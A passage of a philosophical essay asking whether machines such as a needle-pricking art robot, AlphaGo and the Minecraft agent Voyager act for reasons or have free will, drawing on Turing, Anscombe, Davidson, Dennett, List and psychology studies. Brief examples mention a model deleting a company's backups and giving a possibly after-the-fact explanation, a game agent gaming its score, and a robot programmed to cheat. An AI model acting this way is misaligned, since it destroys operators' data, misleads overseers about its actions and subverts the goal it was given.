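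The computing pioneer Douglas Hartree made a similar argument a century later. In November 1946 he wrote to The Times to object to the phrase "electronic brain", which Lord Mountbatten had used in a speech the week before (Proudfoot, 2020, *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*). Hartree thought the phrase would lead people to believe that a computer could think for itself. In a 1949 book he wrote that the designer and the operator have to do all the thinking beforehand, and that the machine then follows their instructions exactly. On this view, any thinking behind a prick from The First Law took place when Reben wrote the program.

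People often quote Lovelace as saying that a machine can do only what we tell it to do. Turing noted in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that the word "only" is not in her sentence. He thought her remark was reasonable given the evidence she had. Hartree accepted that engineers might one day build equipment that learned, and Turing agreed. Turing added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough speed and storage it could have imitated any learning machine built later.

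Turing's best-known reply restates the objection as the claim that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He answered that machines often surprised him, mostly because he calculated in a hurry. He would assume that the voltage in one place was the same as in another, forget that he had only assumed it, and be surprised by the result. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to miss this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. He had also written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict from its answers how it would respond to an untried number.

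Turing's surprise at the voltages is a poor example of a machine originating something, because it came from his own carelessness. He expected critics to object that such surprises come from a creative act by the observer and that the machine deserves no credit for them. He replied that finding something surprising takes just as much creativity when it comes from a man or a book. But the book example weakens his case, because when the ending of a detective story surprises a reader, the credit goes to the novelist rather than the book.

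Proudfoot quotes a radio talk from the next year in which Turing said that if a program led a machine to do something interesting as well as unanticipated, he would be inclined to say that the machine "had originated something". He accepted that a machine does only what we order it to do, unless it is faulty, but he saw no reason to suppose that we know what the consequences of our orders will be.

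Turing's comparison with teaching is a better argument. In 1947 he imagined a machine that had altered its own instructions beyond recognition but was still doing worthwhile calculations. He compared it to a pupil who has learnt a lot from his master and added much more by his own work. In 1948 he wrote that a teacher would be pleased with such a pupil's discoveries, but would not claim them unless he had taught them to the pupil.

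This argument does not depend on surprise. A mathematics teacher may be sure that her best pupil will solve a problem, but the solution is still his unless she worked it out herself and told him the answer. Turing thought that a learning machine's teacher could predict its behaviour to some extent while knowing little about what went on inside it. The comparison with the pupil fits the learned-aim robot, whose makers never gave it the rule of striking people who look away, but not The First Law, whose software does not learn and so has added nothing to what Reben put in.

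"Originate" is also ambiguous, since it can mean producing something new or being the source of an act. A pickpocket who uses a centuries-old trick produces nothing new, but he is still the source of the theft. A machine could likewise be the source of a harm that isn't new. Lovelace's remark therefore matters to Reben's claim only if it means that the Engine is not the source of anything it does.

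### Free will and the colour of tomatoes

Proudfoot thinks Turing's interest in surprise makes sense if he took free will to depend partly on how observers respond. Philosophers call such concepts response-dependent, and colour is their usual example. According to one such theory, a tomato is red if and only if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions. In Proudfoot's similar formula for free will, an agent has it if and only if the agent appears to have it to normal observers in normal conditions, in the world as it actually is. An act could then be free even though the laws of physics determine it, just as a tomato is red even though its particles have no colour.

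The impression that counts is a normal observer's under normal conditions, just as a white wall does not become red because somebody looks at it under a red lamp. Proudfoot takes her normal observer of a machine from Turing's remarks on teaching. This is someone who has trained the machine but does not know its engineering. Turing wanted a highly competent schoolmaster to do the training, and wanted to forbid him any detailed knowledge of the machine's inner workings. The normal conditions are a long course of training in which the teacher gradually lets the machine make more choices, until he no longer needs to interfere.

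A visitor who puts a finger under Reben's needle for a few seconds is not an observer of this kind, and the robot cannot learn from a teacher. So even a theory that connects surprise with free will does not support Reben's claim.

The comparison with colour also has a weakness. A chemist who knows exactly how the pigment in a tomato absorbs light still sees the tomato as red. But Turing thought that people stop regarding something as thinking, and call it "unimaginative donkey-work", once they can see the cause and effect at work in it. If free will is similar, the theory has to leave out the observers who know most about the machine, which is odd because knowing less does not usually make someone a better judge.

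Proudfoot could answer that this applies to people too, since Turing was talking about causes in a brain. A neuroscientist who traced every signal in a friend's brain might also stop seeing any thought there. But it would be more natural to say that the neuroscientist had overlooked the friend's thinking than that the friend thinks only because most people cannot trace the signals. Proudfoot also asks whether moral responsibility requires a more substantial kind of free will than this. She notes that philosophers with similar theories believe theirs are compatible with full accountability.

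### Move 37

Delacroix (2021) thinks, in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, that Turing changed the subject from originality to surprise, which Lovelace's notes never mention. Surprising people is neither necessary nor sufficient for originating something. Many unrecognised artists have used new methods and surprised nobody, and someone can astonish an audience simply by following instructions that another person designed for that purpose. A mother often cannot predict what her toddler will do, but she does not necessarily think the toddler is original.

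Delacroix calls a surprise trivial if it only exposes the limits of what somebody knew or had worked out, as Turing's voltages did. Other surprises make people reconsider how they understand something. Her example is a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. No expert had anticipated the value of move 37 of the second game, and it forced experts to rethink assumptions about strategy that they had all shared.

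She nevertheless denies that AlphaGo originated anything. She thinks the experts did, because they saw what the move called into question when they could have dismissed it as just another new move. In her view, originating something requires trying to interpret the expectations people share and to challenge them while remaining intelligible. In 2021 she thought only humans had the powers of interpretation this requires, a view that is harder to maintain now that language models can discuss such expectations at length.

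Her verdict seems to give AlphaGo too little credit. Although the experts came up with a new understanding of the game, they did not come up with the move. DeepMind reported that the program had put the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo played it anyway because its search, which compared the likely results of different moves, rated it highly. If anything makes move 37 look like AlphaGo's own choice, it is this comparison, in which the experts' astonishment played no part.

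A choice also doesn't have to meet Delacroix's standard for originality. A shopper who picks the usual brand of soap makes a choice without challenging anyone's expectations. Each prick from The First Law is a trivial surprise in her sense, because visitors already know that the needle may come down. Some people have probably had a deeper surprise on learning that anyone would build such a robot, but Reben caused that surprise by building it.

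### When the designer cannot explain the result

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, a 2001 paper, propose a test based on what the designer can explain. They were dissatisfied with Turing's imitation game, in which a machine succeeds if a questioner takes it for a person, because it encourages programmers to build machines that trick people. A machine passes their Lovelace Test, as Vice summarises it, if it meets three conditions:

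1. It produces something that its designers did not engineer it to produce.
2. The result is not a hardware fluke, and comes from processes that the machine can reproduce.
3. The designers cannot explain how their code led to the result.

Being unable to explain a result is different from being unable to predict it. The engineer Robert Marks emphasises this in *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test*, an excerpt from his book. He writes that programs often produce results nobody anticipated, and that the question is whether the programmer can explain them afterwards.

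The maker of the random-source robot cannot predict any strike, but can explain each one afterwards from the detector's records, which show that an atom decayed in time. The maker of the formula robot can do the same from a record of the clock readings. So both robots fail the test, as does a corroded land mine, whose irregular firing is a hardware fault. Using the test avoids Reben's mistake in all three cases.

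The learned-aim robot is harder to judge because it is unclear what counts as an explanation. Its makers can trace every step of arithmetic from a camera picture to the motor. If that is an explanation, no program on an ordinary computer could pass the test, however intelligent it was. If an explanation must instead be something a person can grasp, such as that the robot strikes people who look away, the robot may pass until its makers notice this pattern and fail from then on. The result would then depend on what the makers knew, as it does under Reben's principle.

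Being inexplicable also does not make something a source of its own acts. A brewer in 1700 might have found that his beer turned sour every summer. He did not intend this, it was not a fluke, and he could not explain it because nobody yet knew that microbes were responsible. But the barrel did not originate anything. Bringsjord and his colleagues meant their test for artificial agents and would not apply it to a barrel. Restricting the test to agents leaves open what makes a machine an agent, which is the question in dispute with The First Law.

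### Triangles, gadgets and a talking robot

People see intention in machines without applying any of these tests. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved in and around a rectangle with a flap like a door. They asked the students to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others wrote about living beings, usually people, who chased, fought or hid from each other.

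The shapes in the film move unpredictably, but each also seems to respond to the others. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, cite brain-scanning studies in which areas involved in thinking about other minds were more active when shapes appeared to move with a purpose than when they moved at random. They also quote Heider, who explained that people see characters in the film because the movement is chaotic on its own but makes sense once they suppose that the shapes have motives.

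Waytz and colleagues suspected that people attribute minds to things partly because they want to understand, predict and control them. Nicholas Epley, one of the researchers, says in Chicago Booth's *are you looking at me* that drivers give little thought to a car that starts, but attribute a mind to one that will not start and get angry with it. In the team's first study, 49 students rated how often their computers went wrong and how far the computers seemed to have minds of their own. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.52, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. Among another 63 students, the correlation between how often computers malfunctioned and how far they seemed to have beliefs and desires was 0.34. However, faulty computers are also annoying, so these figures do not show that unpredictability led the students to see minds in them.

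In the next four studies, the researchers changed the conditions themselves. Higher numbers in the table mean that people saw more of a mind.

| What the researchers varied | People | Average rating | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether descriptions made gadgets unpredictable or predictable | 32 | 2.02 against 1.69 | 1 to 7 |
| The same, with people in a brain scanner | 23 | 2.73 against 1.58 | 1 to 5 |
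| Whether a robot answered "yes" to 5, 8 or 2 of 10 questions | 55 | 1.87, 1.57 and 1.26 | 1 to 5 |
| Whether people earned money for predicting a robot or just watched it | 63 | 2.20 against 1.65 | 1 to 7 |

One of the gadgets was Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels. Some people read that they could program it either to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed the snooze button. Others read only that it would do one or the other. The second group could neither predict nor control Clocky, so the study does not fully separate unpredictability from lack of control. The brain scans showed more activity for unpredictable gadgets in a region behind the forehead that people use when thinking about other minds, though it also has other functions, such as processing rewards.

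The study with the answering robot comes closest to Reben's case. Visitors to a Chicago museum typed yes-or-no questions to what they believed was the operating system of Asimo, a humanoid robot. The answers came in a random order, regardless of the questions. People saw the most mind in the robot when it answered "yes" half the time, the least predictable mix of two answers. The difference was statistically clear only against the robot that mostly answered "no". The robot understood nothing in any of the conditions, so better understanding cannot explain the higher ratings.

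In the study with payments, everyone watched the same six clips of a robot doing things such as clearing a table, and each clip stopped before the end. People who could earn a dollar for each correct prediction saw more of a mind in the robot. Since the clips were identical, the difference must have come from their wish to predict what it would do.

These effects were small, and most average ratings were near the bottom of the scale. People who say a gadget has a mind of its own may not mean it very seriously, although the researchers told participants in the gadget study to take the questions literally. People also don't simply think of unpredictability as human. When the team asked 39 people whether predictable or unpredictable movement was more typical of a human, 24 chose predictable movement.

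A final study reversed the procedure. The researchers asked 42 people to think of some things as having minds, and to describe others as a behaviourist would, without mentioning thoughts or feelings. The things included a puppy, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes. People felt that they understood and could predict the ones with imagined minds slightly better. So people may attribute intentions to something puzzling to make it less puzzling. This complicates Reben's view that the robot's unpredictability is a sign that it decides, because a visitor who concludes that the needle prefers nervous people thinks they have found a pattern and expects to predict the next prick.

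Familiarity with a machine does not always make people see less of a mind in it. In a study published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 US residents about language models. Most allowed at least some possibility that the models had conscious experiences, and frequent users were more inclined to think so. This may be because people who already suspect a chatbot has a mind use it more. Still, fluent conversation probably gives people a reason, largely unrelated to surprise, to see a mind.

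### A robot that cheats

A sudden prick is both harmful and unexpected, and harm seems to strengthen the impression of intention. Waytz and colleagues cite experiments by Morewedge in which people were more likely to attribute an event to an intentional agent if it was bad, and also if it was unexpected.

In 2010 Elaine Short, Justin Hart and colleagues at Yale tested how people react to a robot that wrongs them in a milder way. Hart's *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics* describes how people played 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against Nico, a humanoid robot modelled on an infant. Nico played fairly with some people, but with others it cheated in three rounds, either by announcing that it had won when it had lost or by changing its gesture to a winning one after seeing the other player's. People attributed more of a mind to the robot when it cheated. They tended to see the false announcements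 as malfunctions and the changed gestures as real cheating.

A robot that changes its gesture also moves more, which could have made it seem more alive. Alexandru Litoiu and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up in 2015 with 83 people, in which the robot always changed its gesture but only sometimes turned a loss into a win. At other times it turned a win into a loss, or a win or a loss into a tie. People were most likely to notice the change, and far more likely to protest aloud, when the robot turned a loss into a win.

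All the changes broke the rules of the game in the same way, so a departure from what people expected cannot by itself explain the difference in their reactions. People reacted most to the change that served a goal at their expense. This is a sensible thing to look for, and something similar would help in judging the needle robots. A robot that waited until its victims relaxed would give better evidence of an aim than any number of random strikes. But people could still be wrong about whose aim it was. The researchers had programmed Nico to cheat, and the robot would also have changed its gesture to lose if they had programmed it to.

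### Choice, guilt and blame

Andrew Monroe, Kyle Dillon and Bertram Malle (2014) tested whether ordinary people think of free will as a soul that starts chains of events without itself having a cause, or as the ability to choose in line with one's desires and without undue constraint. In two studies, people judged written descriptions of agents, including humans and robots, that differed in whether they seemed able to choose and whether they had a soul. The ability to choose strongly predicted how much free will people attributed to an agent and how much they blamed it, while having a soul made little or no difference.

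So people do not seem to rule out free will in a machine just because it is a machine. But they judge free will by whether the agent can choose and act on its desires. That standard does not support Reben either, because a robot can be unpredictable without having any desires.

People also attribute guilty states of mind to machines. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 people a story in which an agent knowingly risks causing serious harm. The agent was a human, a group such as a company, or an AI-controlled robot, and the harm either happened or did not. People judged the act about equally wrong and the agent about equally blameworthy whether the agent was a human, a group or a robot. They also attributed similar levels of recklessness and desire to do harm to all three.

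To check whether people were speaking loosely, as when someone says that a car does not want to start, the researchers let participants say that the robot "knew" of the risk only in a metaphorical sense. Participants were largely unwilling to choose this option. Unexpectedly, they blamed the robot less when the harm happened than when it did not. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people may have sensed that blaming the robot for actual harm would excuse the humans responsible.

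*Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) reports a related experiment in which 347 participants were given a description of an AI system that risks poisoning people by using a new fertiliser. The more sophisticated the described system was, the more readily participants held that it knew about the risk, and the more they blamed it. They also shifted some of the blame away from its human user.

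These experiments show much about what people count as guilt, but they cannot establish that any machine is guilty. When a story describes an agent that knowingly takes a risk, the agent's knowledge is part of the story, and participants may simply have accepted it. With a real robot, somebody would first have to find out whether it represented the risk at all.

### When an impression is evidence

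People's impressions could still be evidence that a machine has an aim, even though people sometimes see intention where there is none. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more often they see intention in machines that have an aim than in machines that do not.

Suppose that one unpredictable gadget in 100 really aims at what it does. Suppose too that onlookers see intention in 90 per cent of the gadgets with an aim and in 60 per cent of those without one. The probability that a gadget has an aim, given that an onlooker sees intention in it, is then

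(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.6)

which is about 1.5 per cent. The onlooker's impression has hardly raised the probability from the original 1 per cent. If onlookers saw intention in only 5 per cent of the gadgets without an aim, the same impression would raise it to about 15 per cent. These figures are invented, but the experiments suggest that real impressions are closer to the first case when the only cue is unpredictability. Random answers made a robot seem to have more of a mind, and so did a dollar for each correct prediction.

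On Proudfoot's theory, observers' responses partly determine whether a machine has free will, and are not just evidence of it. But the people in these experiments were not normal observers in her sense. They had asked a robot ten questions, watched a few clips or read a paragraph, and none had spent months teaching a machine.

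## What acting for reasons would require of a machine

People see intentions in machines so readily that their impressions cannot settle whether a machine has any. Philosophers of action instead work out what an intention is and then look for one. Their main accounts connect intentions with reasons, and none requires an agent to be unpredictable. Having reasons often makes people easier to predict, as it does when List orders a drink.

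### The question "Why?"

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. In this sense, "Why?" is a request for a reason for acting, though it is hard to say exactly what that excludes. Someone who knocks a cup off a table can answer "because I was startled", which gives a cause of the movement but not a reason for it. People who say they did not know they were doing something, or that the movement was involuntary, reject the question altogether. Someone who answers "for no particular reason" still accepts the question, because they grant that there could have been a reason and report that there was none.

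If a visitor asked why the robots struck, the answer would be that an atom decayed, for the random-source robot, or that two digits of a large number came to 02, for the formula robot. Both answers name causes, as "I was startled" does. People can whistle or doodle for no particular reason because they do other things for reasons. Anscombe argued that if "for no particular reason" were the only answer anyone ever gave, there would be no such thing as intentional action. This counts against the comparison a defender of Reben might draw between the robots' strikes and whistling or doodling, because these two robots never have a reason for anything.

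The learned-aim robot seems to come closer to acting for reasons. It lowers the needle to prick a finger, and it pricks the finger to get a gasp. Anscombe gives the example of a man who moves his arm up and down to work a pump, works the pump to fill a household's water supply, and fills the supply to poison the people who live there. Each answer to "Why?" gives a wider description of what he is doing, and the last answer states the intention behind all the rest.

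She also held that a person cannot do one thing in order to achieve another once he accepts that the first will not lead to the second. Suppose every visitor to the learned-aim robot wears a steel thimble, in plain view of the camera, and so does not gasp when struck. None of the volunteers wore one during training, so nothing in the software connects thimbles with silence. The arm would keep striking visitors who looked away, even though none of them gasped. "To get a gasp" explains why training left the robot with this habit, but it is a poor explanation of the strikes on visitors wearing thimbles. It would be a better one if the makers had left the learning program running, because the robot would then stop striking them after enough silent strikes.

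Even a robot that pricked people to make them gasp might not be hurting them intentionally. In one version of Anscombe's pump story, the man knows that the water he is pumping is poisonous but says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. Anscombe did not count this among the answers that mark an act as intentional, though she also asked whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) does count the poisoning as intentional, although the man did not intend the harm. The robot is further from intentional harm than he is, because he knows about the poison, while the robot has no record of injury or pain. So a machine might choose a harmful act without choosing the harm.

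Anscombe allowed that animals have intentions, as a cat does when it stalks a bird, although they cannot answer her question "Why?". Language models answer it readily, but their answers may be false. She compared a shopper's list with one that a detective writes while following the shopper around. If the list and the basket do not match, the mistake is in the basket when the list is the shopper's, but in the list when it is the detective's. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit" (Thompson 1998, *Intention*). Suppose that a model deletes a company's backups and then explains that it was trying to free disk space. That explanation might have guided the deletion, as the shopper's list guides the shopping, or it might be like the detective's list, a plausible account that the model put together afterwards from the record of what it had done.

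### Reasons that are also causes

Richter, in *Intention in G.E.M. Anscombe (1919–2001)*, explains that for Anscombe an intention is a part or aspect of the act rather than an earlier event that causes it. In papers collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Davidson argued that reasons must be causes. He held that someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude, such as a desire or a sense of duty, to acts of a certain kind and believes that this act is of that kind. For example, a man saws a piano in half because he wants to throw it out of the window and believes that sawing it will help. The desire and the belief justify the sawing in a very thin sense, since they show what counted in its favour from his point of view.

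A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. A woman might want to annoy her neighbour and know that her trumpet practice annoys him, but practise only because she has a concert on Friday. Davidson thought the difference was causation, so her wish to annoy him would be the reason she practised only if it helped cause her to practise.

Donald Davidson at first thought that the word "intention" did not name any state of a person. He changed his mind after considering people who intend to do something, such as build a squirrel house, but have not yet taken any step towards it. Most philosophers of action now follow him in treating intention as a mental state, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though some of Anscombe's followers still resist. Treating intention this way makes it easier to ask about intentions in software, which can store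 a plan for hours before executing it.

For a machine to act for a reason in Davidson's sense, one part of it would have to work as a desire and another as a belief, and the two together would have to cause its movement. Two such parts are hard to find in the learned-aim robot, whose settings lead straight from a camera picture to a strike. Suppose, however, that its makers add software that estimates how loudly a visitor would gasp at each possible movement and then commands the movement with the highest estimate. The estimates work somewhat like beliefs, and the rule of picking the loudest gasp works like a desire. If the software learns that thimbles prevent gasps, the robot will leave people with thimbles alone, even though the rule has not changed.

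### The nervous climber

Davidson himself saw that a desire and a belief can cause the act they favour without making it intentional. He imagines a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do that. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens, but he never chose to let go and did not do it intentionally.

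Something similar could happen to the upgraded needle robot. Suppose that an electromagnet holds its arm up and the power supply is failing. A visitor looks away, the estimate for a strike jumps, and the software starts calculating when to move. The calculation draws so much current that the magnet weakens and the needle drops before the software has commanded anything. The goal and the estimate caused the prick, and the prick produced the gasp that was the robot's goal, but the robot did not choose to strike, just as the climber did not choose to let go.

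An investigator could therefore find a harmful goal in a machine, a harm that served the goal, and a causal chain from one to the other without establishing that the machine did the harm intentionally. The chain has to run in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that is. He thought the problem was worse inside the agent than outside. In an outside case, which he took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that the result must come about roughly as the agent had reasoned that it would. This rules out the shooting, since the killer presumably hadn't reasoned that pigs would trample his victim, but it doesn't rule out the case of the climber, whose muscles do just what his reasoning recommended.

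We can separate the cases by changing the belief about the means. If the climber had thought he could shed the weight only by gripping harder, his nerves might still have loosened his hold. The makers could also teach the upgraded robot that people gasp loudest when the needle hovers just above the skin. A working robot would then hold the needle there, but one with the failing magnet would still drop it whenever it found a promising visitor. The working robot's action depends on what its software represents as the way to get a gasp, while the faulty robot's drop depends only on how hard its processor is working.

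This helps with the magnet but is not a complete answer. A technician could read the robot's plan from a screen and move the arm by hand to carry it out. The movement would depend on the plan in the right pattern, but it would be at least partly the technician's act. Harry Frankfurt suggested in 1978 that a movement counts as an agent's action only if the agent guides it while it happens. A driver coasting downhill guides the car even if he never touches the brake, because he is ready to use it. Frankfurt's account fits many actions, but a dart player or a robot with a very fast arm cannot correct a movement once it is under way.

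### Predicting a machine from its goals

Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume it will work as its designer intended, as most people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we credit it with goals and with the beliefs it ought to have in its position, and expect it to do what would serve those goals given those beliefs. Dennett defines an intentional system, in a definition List quotes, as anything about which the intentional stance yields many useful predictions.

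This nearly reverses Reben's principle. He treats a machine's unpredictability as a sign that it decides, whereas Dennett counts a machine as a believer with goals because attributing those goals to it makes its behaviour predictable. Someone who thinks the random-source robot wishes to hurt people can still predict its behaviour only from the 30 per cent rate. Attributing a goal to the formula robot doesn't help either, because the clock reading alone determines what it does. But someone who assumes that the learned-aim robot wants gasps might guess, without having watched it, that it would favour visitors who are looking away.

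Many people find Dennett's definition too dependent on the person doing the interpreting, and List alters it for that reason. He treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent, and not as what makes it one, just as a driving licence is evidence that he can drive but does not give him the ability. Scientists believe in gravity on similar grounds, because it explains what they observe. List then sets three conditions for free will:

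1. Intentional agency: the system can act in a goal-directed way, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it has different courses of action to choose from.
3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires or intentions are the causes that make the difference to what it does.

He connects the second condition with the first. To explain a vote by the voter's goals, a political scientist assumes that there were several parties to choose from, that the voter somehow compared them, and that the comparison led to the vote. Such an explanation accounts for why the voter did one thing and not another, so it requires that the voter had an alternative.

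For the third condition, List uses two counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if things were different. His intention to vote "yes" in a committee makes the difference to his raising his arm if he would not have raised it without the intention, and would still have raised it in other, similar circumstances in which he had the intention. A detailed state of his brain is less likely to satisfy the first counterfactual, because he would probably have raised his arm even if a few neurons had fired differently.

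| List's condition | Random-source robot | Formula robot | Learned-aim robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional agency | No goal helps to explain its strikes | No goal helps to explain its strikes | The goal of a gasp helps somewhat |
| Alternative possibilities | Chance leaves two outcomes open, but it compares nothing | The digits and a cut-off are enough to explain each strike | Doubtful, since it does not compare striking with holding off |
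| Causal control | The decay makes the difference | The clock reading makes the difference | What it registers about the visitor makes the difference, but its goal may not |

The two counterfactual tests are not very demanding. In the formula robot, a result below 30 passes both, since the needle would have stayed up without it and would come down on any other occasion with it. But the result is not a belief or a goal, so the third condition is useful only once there is some reason to think a system has goals. The upgraded robot with the failing magnet is a more serious problem. If the magnet weakens every time the software finds a promising visitor, and never otherwise, the state that favours a strike passes both tests, yet the robot still doesn't control its arm. List says the account of control could be spelled out further, and that account probably needs to include something like the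 test of changing the robot's belief about the means.

### Why a chess program might not count

These conditions may include too many machines. A thermostat can be described as believing that the room is cold and wanting it warmer, and a chess program scores the legal moves and picks the highest. List excludes both because a mechanical explanation is enough for them. For the chess program, that explanation is a fixed rule that leads from each board position to one next position. It doesn't mention options or goals, and List thinks it explains the play as well as one that does.

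That is convincing for the thermostat but much less so for chess. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, so nobody could write out the rule position by position. The only short way to state it is that the program looks for the move with the highest score, and List concedes in a footnote that someone who needs the score to define the rule may not have eliminated choice. An opponent who wants to predict a strong program's move also has to ask what the best move would be. Dennett used chess computers as a standard example of a system best treated as having goals.

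List adds that if an AI system is so complex that people cannot in practice explain its behavior without mentioning goals, they can attribute choice to it as they do to human beings. A strong chess program seems to meet that standard, at least within the game. List could accept this with little change to his view, because he thinks that agency can be rich or narrow and that judgments of free will may come in degrees. A program that chooses only among chess moves would be at the narrow end. The learned-aim robot would rank lower still, because a short description that mentions no goal, "it strikes people who look away", predicts most of what it does.

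### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), ask what an agent would do if the reasons were different. They hold fixed the process that led to the act, such as ordinary deliberation, and imagine it at work in other situations. An agent using that process must be able to recognise reasons in a pattern that makes sense, including some moral reasons. In at least one situation, the agent must also recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it. A thief who would have left the wallet alone if he had seen its owner coming back meets this last condition, but someone with a compulsion so strong that no reason could ever stop him does not.

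If we keep the learned-aim robot's software fixed and vary the visitors, very little counts as a reason against striking. The robot treats a small child, a man with a blood-clotting disorder or a woman begging it to stop differently only if the camera picture looks more or less like the ones that came before loud gasps. If people who beg tend to look away, and looking away has tended to come before loud gasps, the robot will strike them more often. The upgraded version responds to more facts, such as whether a visitor is wearing a thimble, but only to facts that bear on whether the visitor will gasp.

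Ville Kokko, in the 2025 convention proceedings of AISB, a British society for research on AI, uses the idea more loosely, as a matter of degree. Even an agent whose only goal is to reach a flag in a field needs to be flexible enough to go around a wall or find a way through a locked door. A human who came across an injured person on the way would normally stop to help, because people have many goals and have to weigh them. Kokko calls a system that mindlessly maximises one score a partial agent, because it has no other goals to weigh against that one or to hold it back.

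Kokko also suggests a way around the luck problem that branching futures create for List. Only the set of options needs to be open, so that the agent can take whichever one it turns out to have reason to take. The step from reasons to choice should be deterministic, so that the better option wins. Martin Luther supposedly said that he could do no other when he stood by his criticisms of the Church. On this view, recanting was among his options, but he would never have chosen it while he held his convictions. A deterministic machine that compares options fits this account well and needs no random switch.

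Fischer and Ravizza think responsibility also requires that the process be the agent's own. People make it their own by taking responsibility for it, usually while growing up. To do this, they must come to see themselves as the source of what they do and accept that others may fairly praise or blame them for it, and they must base these views on suitable evidence. Plum has never taken responsibility for the neuroscientists' direct manipulation, which is why Fischer excuses him in that case.

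The needle robots have no view of themselves, so none of them meets this requirement. A language model can write that it accepts the blame, but a model that learned from human apologies would write such sentences whether or not it saw itself that way. Under this requirement, a thief who came to believe that nobody is ever responsible might no longer own his deliberation, even though he deliberates exactly as before. Ownership in this sense therefore seems to matter more to whether blame is fair than to whether someone chose.

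### An agent in Minecraft and an imaginary drone

The Finnish philosopher Frank Martela argues that some current AI agents meet all three of List's conditions. *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Aalto University's announcement of his 2025 paper, describes his two examples. One is Voyager, a large language model agent that plays the video game Minecraft. The other is the "Spitenik", a fictional killer drone with the cognitive functions of present-day drones.

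Voyager proposes its own next task, such as making a better pickaxe, and writes a program to carry it out. If the program fails, it reads the error messages and the state of the game and tries again, and it saves the programs that work. The best way to predict what it will do next is to ask what it is trying to make and what it still lacks. Unlike the needle robot, which kept striking thimbles, Voyager also meets Anscombe's condition on doing one thing in order to achieve another, at least on the surface, because it changes its method when the method does not lead to the goal.

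The Spitenik is weaker evidence because Martela made it up. It has whatever goals and options he gave it, so it can show only that a machine of that kind would qualify.

*Artificial intelligence and free will* (Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care, 2025) reproduces Martela's abstract, in which he says these agents have "functional free will". An observer attributes it to them because nothing else would explain and predict their behaviour. Martela does not claim that the agents are conscious or that they have "physical free will", in which intentions alter chains of physical causes. List agrees with much of this but dislikes the distinction because it makes functional free will sound like a lesser kind. He thinks free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind for machines to lack.

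List treats observers' need to assume that an agent has free will as evidence about the agent, not as the source of its free will. If the need were the source, an observer who could predict Voyager from its numerical settings alone would take its free will away. That would repeat Reben's mistake, which implies that finding the lost program would have stopped the formula robot from choosing. The evidence for Voyager is fairly good, because it has stored tasks, tries ways to complete them, and drops the ways that fail.

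### Goals that came from somebody else

Several philosophers deny that this amounts to real agency, because the goals are not the machine's. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagines software that monitors people's mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when its information is ambiguous. She argues that the software's workings alone cannot explain this caution, because it makes sense only given the designers' goal of getting people to seek help. Such a system may set goals of its own, but these are steps towards the goals that people gave it. Rehak (2025) goes further in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, holding that agency requires an intention of one's own and that AI systems are tools because their "intentions" are set from outside.

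Popa accepts that AI systems can have a minimal kind of agency, and mainly denies that they can be morally responsible. Rehak's conclusion is harder to defend. A bodyguard takes on the goal of protecting a client from an employer, but still chooses where to stand and when to draw a gun. Where a goal came from is a different question from whether it now guides what a system does, and the same reply applied to Dretske's view of learning.

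Some machines also have goals that nobody supplied, at least not knowingly. Kokko mentions a program that was meant to play a computer game well but learned to pile up points by moving back and forth on the spot. Its designers chose the score as a stand-in for good play, so a human goal explains why the program exists and why it seeks points, but not why it moves back and forth. Similarly, if a trained model deletes backups to free disk space, a person supplied the goal of freeing space but not the plan of deleting the backups. When the plan is the harmful part, the human goal does not explain it.

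### Machines that work under supervision

Sven Nyholm accepts that self-driving cars and automated weapons have significant forms of agency, but he calls that agency collaborative. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier quotes his description of a hierarchy in which machines act under people's supervision and authority. A self-driving car, for example, does not set out until somebody gives it a destination. Van Lier applied this view to language models in 2023. Because a chatbot wrote nothing without a prompt and its user had to judge whether the result made sense, she treated the text as the joint product of the user and the model.

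List replies that he attributes free will to a system only while it is making choices. A hibernating animal is still an agent when it wakes up, and a machine that waits for instructions may be one when it gets them. He imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for a long time and responds flexibly to threats nobody defined in advance. Its human partner may have done nothing for weeks except give the first order.

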